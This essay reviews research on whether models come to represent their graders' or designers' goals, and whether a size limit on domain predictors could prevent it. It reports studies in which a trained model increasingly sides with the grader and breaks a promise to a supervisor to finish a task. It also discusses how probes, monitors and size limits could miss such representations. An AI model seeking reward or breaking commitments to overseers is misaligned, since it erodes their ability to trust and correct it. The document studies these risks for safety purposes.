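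Ordinary behaviour can't reveal whether a model is following the grader or its developers when both want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model on artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and the company's leadership prefers single ones. The other copy's documents reverse this. If R₁ is how often the first copy uses double quotation marks and R₂ is how often the second does, the measure is

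Δ = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

An earlier version of the method failed because it gave the model only one party's preference, and models often inferred that the other authorities wanted the same thing. Giving the model two parties' conflicting preferences removed this ambiguity. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of a model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the company's leadership. The method mostly identified which party each version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader over users in three of four sets of tasks.

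They then applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its choices between other parties changed little. In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it 87 percent of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent if they described one that rewards honesty. The early version broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. The formula gives a Δ of about 4.2 for the late version and 0.7 for the early one.

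This experiment compared four versions of one model, taken from different stages of a single training run, so the rise happened with no increase in model size. It doesn't identify a size at which reward-seeking begins, but it suggests that any such size would depend on how much reinforcement learning a model has had.

A low Δ also doesn't show that a model lacks a representation of the grader, because a model could represent the grader's wishes perfectly and still do what its developers want. Evidence about the representation has to come from inside the model. Højmark and colleagues cite some from Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5. Linear probes showed that the model distinguishes environments that are easy to cheat in from those that are not, and pushing its activations away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This evidence, however,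 comes from a large general model.

The increase during training may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect by comparing the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret, because the artificial documents needed a lot of adjustment before they worked reliably.

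### How training could spread a representation of the grader

Recent theoretical work examines why reinforcement learning makes some traits more common. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by the AI safety organization Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures behind such changes. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to track how natural selection changes the average of a trait. In a simulation, traits that were not part of the reward function still spread if they tended to occur in answers that earned a high reward.

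In the simplest case, a share p of a model's answers display the trait, and those answers earn d more reward on average than the rest. The rate at which the trait spreads is then proportional to the covariance between trait and reward:

Cov = p(1 − p)d

If d is 0.2 and half the answers show the trait, this is 0.05. If one answer in a thousand shows it, this is about 0.0002, so the trait starts to spread 250 times more slowly. If no answers show it, this kind of selection can't make the trait more common.

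Size could matter here through p. If the trait is anticipating the grader, and a small model almost never does it, reinforcement learning would take a long time to make it common, even if it would raise the reward. But *Physics of RL*, an analysis of a mathematical toy model, suggests that more varied training could make up for a low starting rate. In the toy model, the variety of tasks needed for reward-seeking to win out follows a roughly straight line on a logarithmic plot against the starting probability of reward-seeking. If that line had a slope of −1, for example, a model that was initially half as likely to reason about reward would need twice as much variety. A size limit that worked for a model trained on one kind of task might therefore fail for the same model trained on many.

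### From language models to domain predictors

General language models are trained on text about exams, software tests, AI companies and graders. Højmark and colleagues relied on this when choosing whose preferences to describe. They expected any capable model to already have concepts of its user, developer and grader, so training could attach a new preference to an existing concept. A chess predictor has no such concepts. It would have to form a variable for the coach from positions and solutions alone, so its onset size could be much higher than a language model's.

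A chess model's ability to recognize tests might also depend on cues that a language model doesn't need. A language model can recognize many tests by their wording, but a chess model would have to use which motifs occur together, how difficulty increases down a sheet of puzzles, or which kinds of puzzle return after a few weeks. If developers shuffled all the puzzles and removed the divisions between sheets, even a very large model could not infer the motif of the week. If they kept the sheets intact, a small model might infer it, because the motif would help with many of its predictions.

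Reward-seeking carries over even less directly. A chess model that only learns to predict recorded solutions does not try answers and get rewarded for them, so the selection described by the Price equation does not operate. Training still favours whatever matches the coach's answer key, including its mistakes. If the coach regularly overlooks a certain defence, a good predictor will learn to overlook it too, but it could learn this as one more pattern in the data. The reinforcement learning results are more relevant to a domain model that acts and gets scored, such as one rewarded for each molecule it proposes.

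An experimenter could adapt the contrastive method to chess without any documents. Two coaches would set puzzles with two equally good winning moves, and each sheet would carry a symbol for the coach who will mark it. One coach would accept only the quicker-looking capture, and the other only the quiet move. After training a model on both coaches' sheets, the experimenter would make two copies and train each on a few more endgame sheets, keeping the coaches' preferences the same for the first copy and swapping them for the second. The experimenter would then test both copies on middlegame puzzles, which this extra training left out. If the second copy swaps its answers there too, the model probably has a variable for what each coach wants and uses it across kinds of puzzle. If its answers change only in endgames, it has probably learned separate habits for each kind. Repeating this with models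 of different widths would measure an onset size for a designer the model knows only through the tasks.

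## Whether such representations appear suddenly as models grow

If representations of task designers' goals appeared suddenly at some model size, developers could find that size by experiment and stay well below it. A size limit is harder to set if the representations appear gradually, or at sizes that vary between training runs. Researchers have debated since 2022 whether the abilities of language models appear suddenly as the models grow.

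### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collected dozens of cases in which models performed at chance over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply. GPT-3 began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. On a test of what a word means in context, even the largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla performed at chance, and PaLM succeeded only at 540 billion parameters.

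Wei and colleagues warned that better data or training can lower the model size at which an ability emerges. For example, one method of training models to follow instructions made models with up to 8 billion parameters worse and helped only much larger ones. Other researchers soon got the same behaviour from smaller models with a different design.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a chess model must find a winning line of ten moves and gets credit only if all ten are right. If it finds each move with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting credit is p¹⁰.

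| Chance of finding each move | Chance of finding all ten | Average number of moves found |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 8 |
| 90% | 35% | 9 |
| 95% | 60% | 9.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 9.9 |

When the model's accuracy on single moves rises from 80 to 95 percent, its score on whole lines rises more than fivefold. A small test set exaggerates the jump further, because a model that finds half the moves would most likely score zero on a test of 100 lines and appear to have no ability.

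Schaeffer and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size, and when they added more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also examined the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92 percent of these abilities appeared under one of two scoring rules, one that gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit only when the model ranks the correct option first.

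Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They found that small models' predictions improved on six tasks while accuracy was still at chance, but they pointed out that all-or-nothing scoring does not explain why the individual steps start to succeed. A smooth measure can also mislead researchers about when a model acquires an ability. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small models on tasks such as sorting and multiplication. The log-probability of the right answer passed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy passed 50 percent. At that midpoint, accuracy was typically between 0 and 15 percent.

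The same problem affects the search for a goal variable. If an experimenter counts the variable as present only when a probe beats its controls by a fixed margin, it may seem to appear suddenly even if it becomes gradually clearer as models grow. Plotting the probe's accuracy and the size of the intervention's effect at every model size would help tell a sudden onset from a gradual one.

### Different outcomes at the same size

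Scoring doesn't explain every jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 transformers at each of several sizes to add long numbers. The models at each size differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers.

At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly could not. The most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size, but the share of runs that scored above 20 percent rose gradually. A researcher who trained one model per size could therefore see either a sudden jump or a steady improvement, depending on the random seeds. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

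The researchers did find one abrupt change. No run succeeded at the smallest sizes, and the first successes appeared at three layers or, when they varied width instead, at two attention heads per layer. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that look up information from earlier in the input. Most runs succeeded only at sizes above these minimums.

Zhao and colleagues then tested language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer and retrained each model with 80 seeds on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 percent of the data, some runs of the smaller model never learned to answer in the right format, while all runs of the larger one scored around chance or better. When questions made up more than 20 percent, every run of the smaller model reached that level too. Increasing the share of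 questions had much the same effect as using a larger model, as we would expect if a feature's utility depends on how often it matters.

Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of telling a designer's goal from a simpler pattern. Transformers learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training questions fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder rule based on word order. Three-layer models applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70 percent on sentences that distinguish the two. Most six-layer models scored 100 percent, but some scored 0 because they consistently applied the word-order rule. A coach's puzzles might fit both a variable for the current lesson and a running count of recent forks. A larger model might apply one of them more consistently, but the random seed could determine which.

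### Abilities that arrive at random times

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when abilities appear during training. They used Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. In one task, a model reads a string of text, then the same string without its last token, and has to supply that token.

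All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned this, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, although the time varied widely between seeds. The probability of the right token stayed very low, then jumped between consecutive saved copies of the model, which were usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Probability is continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have produced this jump.

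The researchers traced the jump to attention. They recorded the attention patterns of the model's heads just after it had learned the task, then imposed those patterns on up to 16 heads in the copy saved just before. This recovered most of the improvement. The earlier copy could already do most of the necessary processing, but its heads attended to the wrong positions.

Experiments on artificial data suggest why size helps. Models with more attention heads learned faster, possibly because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. Longer inputs made the search harder. In one task, models had to infer which of 256 rules generated a sequence of states. When each state had 512 cells, they made no progress in 10,000 steps, but they learned almost immediately once the researchers biased their attention towards the relevant cells. A chess model that infers the week's motif must also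 find the relevant evidence among earlier puzzles. The point at which larger models begin to infer the motif might therefore depend on the length of the sheets and the number of heads as well as on parameter count.

Baherwani and colleagues' language models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. Each result also concerns a single test example. A model learns different examples of the same task at different times, so its average score over many examples would rise more gradually.

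Some differences between sizes persist through very long training. According to *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model could retrieve a label by its class after training on 630 billion tokens, while the 1-billion-parameter model still could not after 4 trillion. But this compares one training run at each size, so we can't tell whether the smaller model would have succeeded with another seed. The evaluation-awareness curves have the same weakness.

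The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes many reported jumps partly to the choice of metric or to mixtures of tasks, but accepts that others are real transitions that occur as model size or training time increases. The experiments with many seeds support this view, and they also show that a real, abrupt transition can happen at different model sizes in different runs.

### A small chance instead of a threshold

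In theory, a feature has a single critical width, but in practice only some training runs near that width may learn it. A model below the usual onset size therefore has a low probability of representing the designer's goal, not a guarantee against it. If each run has a probability q of learning the representation, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs learns it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

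If the chance of this happening is 5 percent per run, there is a 64 percent chance that it happens at least once in 20 runs. At 1 percent per run, the chance is still 18 percent.

Developers often train a model many times, with different settings or new data, and keep the version that predicts best. If representing the goal improves prediction, they are more likely to keep a version that represents it. In the extreme case, every version that represents the goal predicts better than every version that doesn't. If each of 20 independent runs then has a 5 percent chance of producing a version that represents the goal, the version developers keep has a 64 percent chance of representing it.

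To keep the chance across 20 runs below 5 percent, developers would need q to be below about 0.26 percent. Even with a perfect test, they would need about 1,170 runs at that size with no detections to show this with 95 percent confidence. By the same calculation, if none of 200 runs succeeds, as at the smallest sizes in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, this shows only that q is below about 1.5 percent. Their addition models took up to six hours each on one graphics processor, so 1,170 similar runs would take up to about 7,000 hours. That many runs would be feasible for very small models but not for large ones.

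Limiting a model's number of layers could guarantee that it cannot perform a computation, if that computation provably needs more layers than the model has. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) used such a limit to create models that could not learn to continue a repeated sequence. The usual mechanism for continuing one requires two layers, and none of five one-layer models learned the task. But nobody has shown that inferring a coach's motif requires more layers than playing good chess does.

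### Emergence as a new internal description

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object to any use of the word "emergence" for jumps in test scores. In physics, they argue, a property is emergent if it allows a shorter description of a system that still predicts what the system does. Engineers can describe a fluid by its pressure and flow without tracking every molecule, and this doesn't require an abrupt change. Sudden improvement also isn't enough for emergence, since a program may start working only when someone adds its last line.

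Krakauer and colleagues would therefore use the term for language models only when researchers can identify simplified internal variables that explain a model's performance. An intention-level abstraction would be a good candidate because it replaces many details of the puzzles with one variable. Much as Dennett did, they describe everyday talk of beliefs and desires as a successful simplified theory of human behaviour.

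Krakauer and colleagues discuss a model trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. Researchers called this emergent although they had not varied the model's size. Krakauer and colleagues think it may be a case of emergence but that the evidence is incomplete, partly because the representation may be a large collection of rules of thumb. On their account, an experimenter looking for a goal variable should ask whether it is compact and whether the model's predictions depend on it. Whether it appears suddenly as models grow is a separate question.

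### Readable, used and visible in behaviour

"Onset" could mean the model size at which a probe can read the coach's motif from the activations, the size at which the model uses the motif to choose moves, or the size at which an observer can tell from the moves that the model is using it. These sizes may differ. The definition of onset size based on probes and interventions requires the motif to be both readable and used, but a developer who watches only the model's moves would measure the third size.

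The closest evidence about intentions comes from *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026). Kwon wrote messages in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. Both versions of each message ended with the same words. In six models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, a probe identified which response the sender wanted with 100 percent accuracy, while a classifier that only counted words did no better than chance.

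Three of the models nevertheless often offered unwanted feedback, respecting the wish for recognition only 57 to 65 percent of the time, compared with 82 to 93 percent for the other three. Pushing their activations along a direction related to the sender's intent raised that rate to between 85 and 98 percent. So all six models represented what the sender wanted, but some often did not act on it. Kwon does not attribute the difference to size, since a 7-billion-parameter model did better than one with 14 billion. These were general language models trained on a great deal of text about people, and even the smallest represented the intent, so the experiment doesn't show at what size such representations appear.

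Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested a simpler kind of information across a wider range of sizes. Their models read a list that paired names with tasks, then some distracting text, and had to recall the task for one name. In Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, a probe did little or no better than guessing among the listed tasks. In models with 1 billion parameters or more, its final accuracy was between 65 and 71 percent and improved little with size. This looks like a size threshold above which a probe can read the task, but again there was only one run per size.

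In a separate experiment on the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the probe reached 97 percent accuracy, while the model's own answers reached 61 percent. Ravulapalli and Chadha could not tell whether one began to improve before the other, partly because the probe was already more accurate than guessing at the first checkpoint.

They also warn that a model's wrong answers don't show that its output has lost the information. Suppose a model always scores option A at 0, and scores option B at −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. It always chooses A, but B's score shows which answer is right. A probe that succeeds where a model fails may therefore find only information that is also in the model's output scores.

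A model may also be able to respond to information before a probe can read it reliably. Early in the 1.4-billion-parameter model's training, pushing its activations towards the right answer corrected 239 of 298 errors, while pushing them towards the answer the probe had read corrected only 56. Since the two pushes are identical whenever the probe is right, the probe must have been wrong on at least 61 percent of the 298 errors. This shows that the model could respond to the signal, but not that it normally used the same direction.

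The gap between what probes can read from a model and what the model can do may be widest when the model is barely large enough for a task. Billa trained transformers with between 405,000 and 151 million parameters and found that probes could extract correct answers before the models could give them. Internal changes clearly preceded good performance only on tasks that were hard relative to a model's capacity; on easy tasks, both happened at about the same time. A developer trying to keep a model just below the size at which such representations appear would be working near the limit of what the model can represent, where its behaviour may be a particularly poor guide to what it represents.

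An internal component that usually precedes an ability does not guarantee that the ability will follow. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds. They learned to continue repeated sequences after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. In every run, an attention head that attends to the previous token appeared first, typically 975 steps earlier. But when Howe changed the language so that this head was also useful for something else, the head appeared in all ten runs in which the ability could not develop. Similarly, finding a fork detector in a chess model would not show that the model was about to represent the coach's lesson.

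Ordinary prompts can also fail to reveal an ability that is already present. Park, Okawa and Lee (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained generative models on toy data and found that changing their activations could make them manipulate a concept before prompts could. Further training can also reveal a hidden ability, or add what is missing. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports that training language models on a task allows weaker models to succeed at it, and that more such training extends this to still weaker models. A chess model that ignores the coach's motif could therefore begin to use it after training on a few hundred more sheets, with no increase in size.

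## How a size limit would be set and how it could fail

Nobody appears to have published a procedure for keeping a model small enough that it won't represent its task designer. The closest precursor, *Failures of throttling logical information*, considers limiting an AI system's computations instead of its size. An overseer would let the system run only computations whose results don't help a separate predictor model the human. The post's author thinks this would fail, partly because the system could ask to run a more powerful program that manipulates the overseer or hides what it is doing. A chess predictor can't ask for more computation, so a size limit avoids that objection. A size limit has other problems, which are easier to see in a concrete procedure reconstructed from the experiments on model size.

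### Finding the onset and choosing a margin

A developer would train chess models at several widths, say 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 units, with the same data and number of steps for all. Each width would be trained with twenty random seeds, because a single seed could easily miss a variable that only some runs learn. The developer would measure how many new puzzles each model solves, then use a probe, its controls and an intervention to look for a variable that tracks the coach's motif.

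Suppose the models become competent at width 128, and the variable first appears at width 512, in one run out of twenty. The developer could then set the limit at 128. With a fixed number of layers, parameter count grows roughly with the square of the width, so a model at the limit would have about a sixteenth as many parameters as one at width 512. If the variable had instead first appeared at width 64, every competent model would be wider than that, and the developer would have to give up on a size limit.

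The probe is a weak point because it needs more data on small models. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 language models to detect things like false statements and harmful requests, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. A probe's error, defined as 1 − AUROC, starts at 0.5 (chance) and falls towards a floor F as the number of labels D grows:

error = F + (0.5 − F) × D₀/(D + D₀)

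D₀ is the number of labels at which the probe's error has fallen halfway from chance to its floor. For false statements, it was 8,200 in a Qwen 2.5 model with half a billion parameters and 240 in one with 72 billion. With 1,000 labels, the formula gives an error of about 0.47 for the small model and 0.14 for the large one. An experimenter would probably conclude that the small model has no information about truth, although a million labels bring its error down to 0.18. Likewise, a developer who used too few labels would place the onset at too large a model size. Labels are easy to get in the chess example, since an experimenter who generates the sheets knows every motif.

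A developer might prefer not to train any model above the onset. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* estimates where an ability will appear using only models that lack it. The researchers fine-tuned weak models (trained them further on a specific task) with different amounts of data D, and fitted the pretraining loss at which the ability appears as k·log(D)^α + C. They then extrapolated this curve to the few examples that a prompt can hold. On four standard tests, the prediction was within 0.1 nats, a unit of loss. In some cases the method worked with a quarter of the computation that the ability required. If developers increase data in proportion to model size, this is about half the parameters, so the method would not predict an onset across a sixteenfold margin.

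### Changing the coach's goal

If a probe finds the current motif, the model may represent the coach or may only have a good summary of the coach's past puzzles. An experimenter could test which by changing the coach's goal and checking whether the model adapts faster than a summary would allow.

Fast adaptation alone proves little. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, trained networks on strings of zeros and ones whose frequencies changed abruptly at hidden points. They measured regret, the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the true frequencies:

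regret at step t = log p*(xₜ) − log p(xₜ)

Here p* is the informed predictor's probability for the symbol that came next, and p is the network's. Regret jumped after each change and then fell quickly. One type of recurrent network matched the best possible predictor for its data by learning how often changes occur, although the data had no designer. When changes came at regular intervals, a network could learn to predict them exactly. The fair comparison for a chess model is therefore a summary that accounts for when the coach is likely to change motifs, rather than a running average.

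A harder test would use data that also record how well the students did on each of thirty motifs. During training, some coaches set the motif that students did worst on, to repair weaknesses, and others set the one they did best on, to build confidence. The experimenter then switches a coach from the first aim to the second. After a few sheets on forks and pins, a model with a variable for the coach's aim should predict a skewer sheet when the students have done best on skewers, even if none has appeared since the switch. A model that stores a separate rule for each motif would have to learn the new pattern separately for each one.

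The experimenter should therefore measure regret only on motifs that have not appeared since the switch. If the model with the aim variable gives the right motif a probability of one half, and the other model spreads its probability evenly over all thirty, the first model's log loss is lower by log₂ 30 − 1, or about 3.9 bits, on each such prediction. A variable that only flips between "worst" and "best" would pass this test. Such a variable would be an intention-level abstraction, but not a representation of the coach as an agent.

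In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues developed a related test of how a model generalizes from a small new dataset. They trained a transformer that predicted the orbits of planets well. When they fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets, it generalized as if a different, nonsensical law of gravity held in each sample of solar systems, so it had not needed Newton's laws to predict the orbits.

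To apply their method to the coach, an experimenter would assign each aim an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, fine-tune a copy of the model on a few labelled sheets, and repeat this many times with new labels. If the model generalizes by aim, the copies should nearly always give two sheets with the same aim the same label, and should give two sheets with different aims different labels about half the time. Models trained on Othello tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, not by the state of the board. A chess model might likewise merge two aims that usually lead to the same next sheet.

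### Goals that small models learn anyway

When a goal shapes nearly every task, its critical width is low, and a competent model may already have learned it. A size limit could then have the opposite of its intended effect. The probes Manek used to detect evaluation awareness worked better on smaller Gemma 2 models, so a developer who shrank a model to remove that information would have made it easier to read.

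Shrinking a model could also make it more likely to represent the goal, because the goal takes less information to describe than the list of tasks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a finding by Morris and colleagues that language models memorize until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalize. At 3.6 bits per parameter and 20 bits per puzzle, a model with 5,000 parameters is full after 900 puzzles, and one half that size after 450. The smaller model would have to generalize sooner, though it might learn a plain summary of the puzzles rather than the goal.

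*Why Larger Models Learn More* suggests that memory can have the opposite effect. Because larger models retain individual examples for longer, they can combine evidence from many of them, which may help them find the structure the examples share. So it is unclear whether having less memory would make a smaller model more likely to learn the goal.

### Training that lowers the onset size

Longer training can make up for some missing size. *Why Larger Models Learn More* starts from a standard formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on an amount of data D:

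L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, and A and B are constants. To get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation, a developer balances model size N and data D so that αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. Unlimited data would remove the B/D^β term. With the paper's values of 0.46 for α and 0.51 for β, a small model trained on unlimited data can match the loss of an efficiently trained model about four times its size, since (1 + 0.46/0.51)^(1/0.46) ≈ 4.

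This matters if loss determines what a model has learned. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* found that models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters did about equally well on its tests at the same pretraining loss. If goal variables behave like that, longer training could cut the sixteenfold margin by a factor of four. But average loss may not determine whether a model learns one rare feature, and extra training did not teach rare tasks to the narrow regression networks or belief tracking to the smallest OLMo 2 model. A fourfold reduction is probably closer to a worst case, although the exponents come from general text and could differ for chess.

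More frequent cues also lower the onset. *Why Larger Models Learn More* suggests that showing a model a task more often may teach it more efficiently than enlarging the model. A developer could make cues more frequent by accident, for instance by removing duplicate games from a mixture of games and puzzle sheets, which increases the share of the data that the coach influences.

Fine-tuning goes further because it can remove most of the competition for capacity. Even the narrow regression networks could represent each task on its own. Fine-tuning a chess model only on the coach's sheets leaves little pressure for it to use its capacity for anything else. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, a few hundred examples were often enough for weaker models to succeed. Rivière and colleagues found that the later training stages of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model markedly improved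 its answers to false-belief stories that didn't contain the word "thinks".

A careful developer would therefore fine-tune the models at every width before testing them and set the limit below the lowest onset found. This method works only for fine-tuning data the developer has thought of. If other people can retrain the model, they might use sheets that reveal the coach's goal much more clearly.

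### More computation per answer

A small network might be able to infer the goal in several passes even if it can't in one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes three ways to use more computation on an answer: reasoning for longer, sampling several answers and choosing among them by vote or verification, and searching over partial solutions.

Extra computation per question can improve scores as much as switching to a much bigger model. In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model given about nine seconds of computation per question matched a 32-billion-parameter model on one test of reasoning about images and beat it on two others. Small models gained the most. The extra computation often lowered scores on tests that mainly required recognizing what was in an image, so it doesn't compensate for every kind of weakness.

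Voting could defeat a size limit in this way, though not in every case. Suppose a small chess model can tell whether it is fork week with 60 percent accuracy, which is too low for the developer's test to count as detection. If the model gave 21 answers with independent errors, the majority answer would be right about 83 percent of the time. Voting would add nothing at 50 percent accuracy, and the gain is smaller when answers share errors, as answers from one model tend to do.

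Several small models could divide the work instead. One might label the motif of each earlier puzzle, a simple program might count the labels, and another model might use the count to predict the next solution. The system would then track the coach's motif even though neither network does so alone. A probe of either network's activations could miss this tracking, but anyone inspecting the system could read the count directly.

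Nobody seems to have tested whether several undersized domain predictors, working together, can recover a designer's goal. The nearest work, *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), combines many calls to general models to solve visual puzzles. Parallel calls explore a puzzle, later calls turn their findings into a rule, and ordinary code applies it. Adding more calls at the rule-writing stage brought diminishing returns. Increasing the variety of initial ideas looked more promising, but copies of one undersized model might supply little variety.

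### Better training methods

A size limit also becomes outdated as developers learn to get more out of each parameter. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures this with capability density. If a model with 2 billion parameters performs as well as a reference model with 6 billion, its density is 3. Among openly available models, the highest density doubled about every three months. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) gives a doubling time of 3.3 months, based on 29 models.

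If the onset size for a goal variable fell at that rate, the sixteenfold margin would last four doublings, or about 13 months. If longer training had already used up a factor of four, the rest would last less than seven months. But the rate is doubtful. Li illustrates it with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on reasoning tests. Unless a much smaller 2026 model would have done as well, that is a tenfold gain in three years, or only one doubling every 11 months. At that pace, the full margin would last more than three and a half years.

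Li also found that the trend does not extend to facts. On about 1,300 questions about obscure facts, such as the year a particular institution was founded, newer models knew no more than older ones of the same size. Li argues that better methods can compress procedures, such as reasoning, but that a model has to store an arbitrary fact explicitly. Inferring a coach's motif is a procedure, while remembering the coach's old puzzles mostly requires storing facts. Better methods might therefore reduce the capacity needed to represent the goal but not the capacity needed to store the list, which would make a small model even more likely to represent the goal.

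A developer who keeps using the old training method avoids this problem but gives up the improvements in chess skill. One who adopts a new method would have to measure the onset again. For a different purpose, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and restricting research into better algorithms.

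### Whether small models are easier to inspect

A limit can be worthwhile even if it sometimes fails. Let p be the probability that a model represents the designer's goal, and m the probability that inspectors miss the representation when it exists. The risk of an undetected representation is pm. If a limit reduces p from 50 to 5 percent while m stays at 20 percent, the risk falls from 10 to 1 percent. If inspectors missed half the cases in small models, the risk would still be only 2.5 percent. The limit reduces the risk as long as it lowers p by a larger factor than it raises m. If small models are easier to inspect, m falls too, and the risk falls further.

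*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives the usual reasons to expect this. Researchers have traced individual attention heads by hand in small models, but models with 70 billion parameters have too many interacting parts for that. Larger models may also pack more features into overlapping directions, which makes each feature harder to isolate.

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) tested this expectation on six models by disabling attention heads until task performance fell by 80 percent. When this takes fewer heads, the mechanism is more concentrated and should be easier to find. The tasks were identifying who receives something in a sentence, continuing a repeated sequence, and recalling facts that every model in the family knew.

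| | Recipient | Repeated sequence | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 5 | could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The two model families differ from each other far more than models of different sizes within a family do. Venkatesh attributes this to groups of heads in Qwen sharing some of their parameters. This sharing also makes the counts hard to compare, since disabling one shared part affects several heads at once. In the two larger Qwen models, the decisive part for recipients and facts was in the first layer, so disabling it may have damaged the model's general processing. The results still give little reason to think that a smaller model of the same design is reliably easier to analyze.

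Developers can make a model easier to understand without making it smaller. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on computer code while forcing most of their parameters to be zero (in the extreme case, all but one in a thousand). The parts of the network needed for simple tasks were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same loss. A researcher needed about a day to understand each of three examples. When Gao and colleagues made the model larger but held the number of nonzero parameters fixed, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. They struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, but that many might be enough for a chess model. However, their most readable models were wide, and extra width may give a model room for the goal variable that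 a size limit is meant to exclude.

The evidence suggests that probes work less well on smaller models. Wu and Wei found that each doubling of model size lowered the smallest achievable error for detecting false statements by between 7 and 24 percent, depending on the model family. This may be partly because smaller models know less. A model that has never learned where someone was born can't represent whether a statement about that person's birthplace is false, however good the probe. Still, a developer who relies on probes to monitor an undersized model should expect more missed cases.

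The best evidence for small models concerns written reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a family of models whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of about 100. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning gave a monitor more information about what it was doing. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one did not fit the trend. A chess predictor that outputs only a move writes no reasoning to monitor. Its developer could train it to write out the lines it considers, but the longer reasoning might also let it infer the coach's goal.

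## What a size limit costs in ability, and the alternatives

An undersized model is one that developers keep smaller than its data and budget would justify. It will usually predict its domain less well than a larger model would. In published comparisons, the effect of a tenfold cut in size ranges from a large loss of ability to no measurable loss.

### The scaling law and a tenfold cut

The standard estimate comes from language models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 of them, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

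L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

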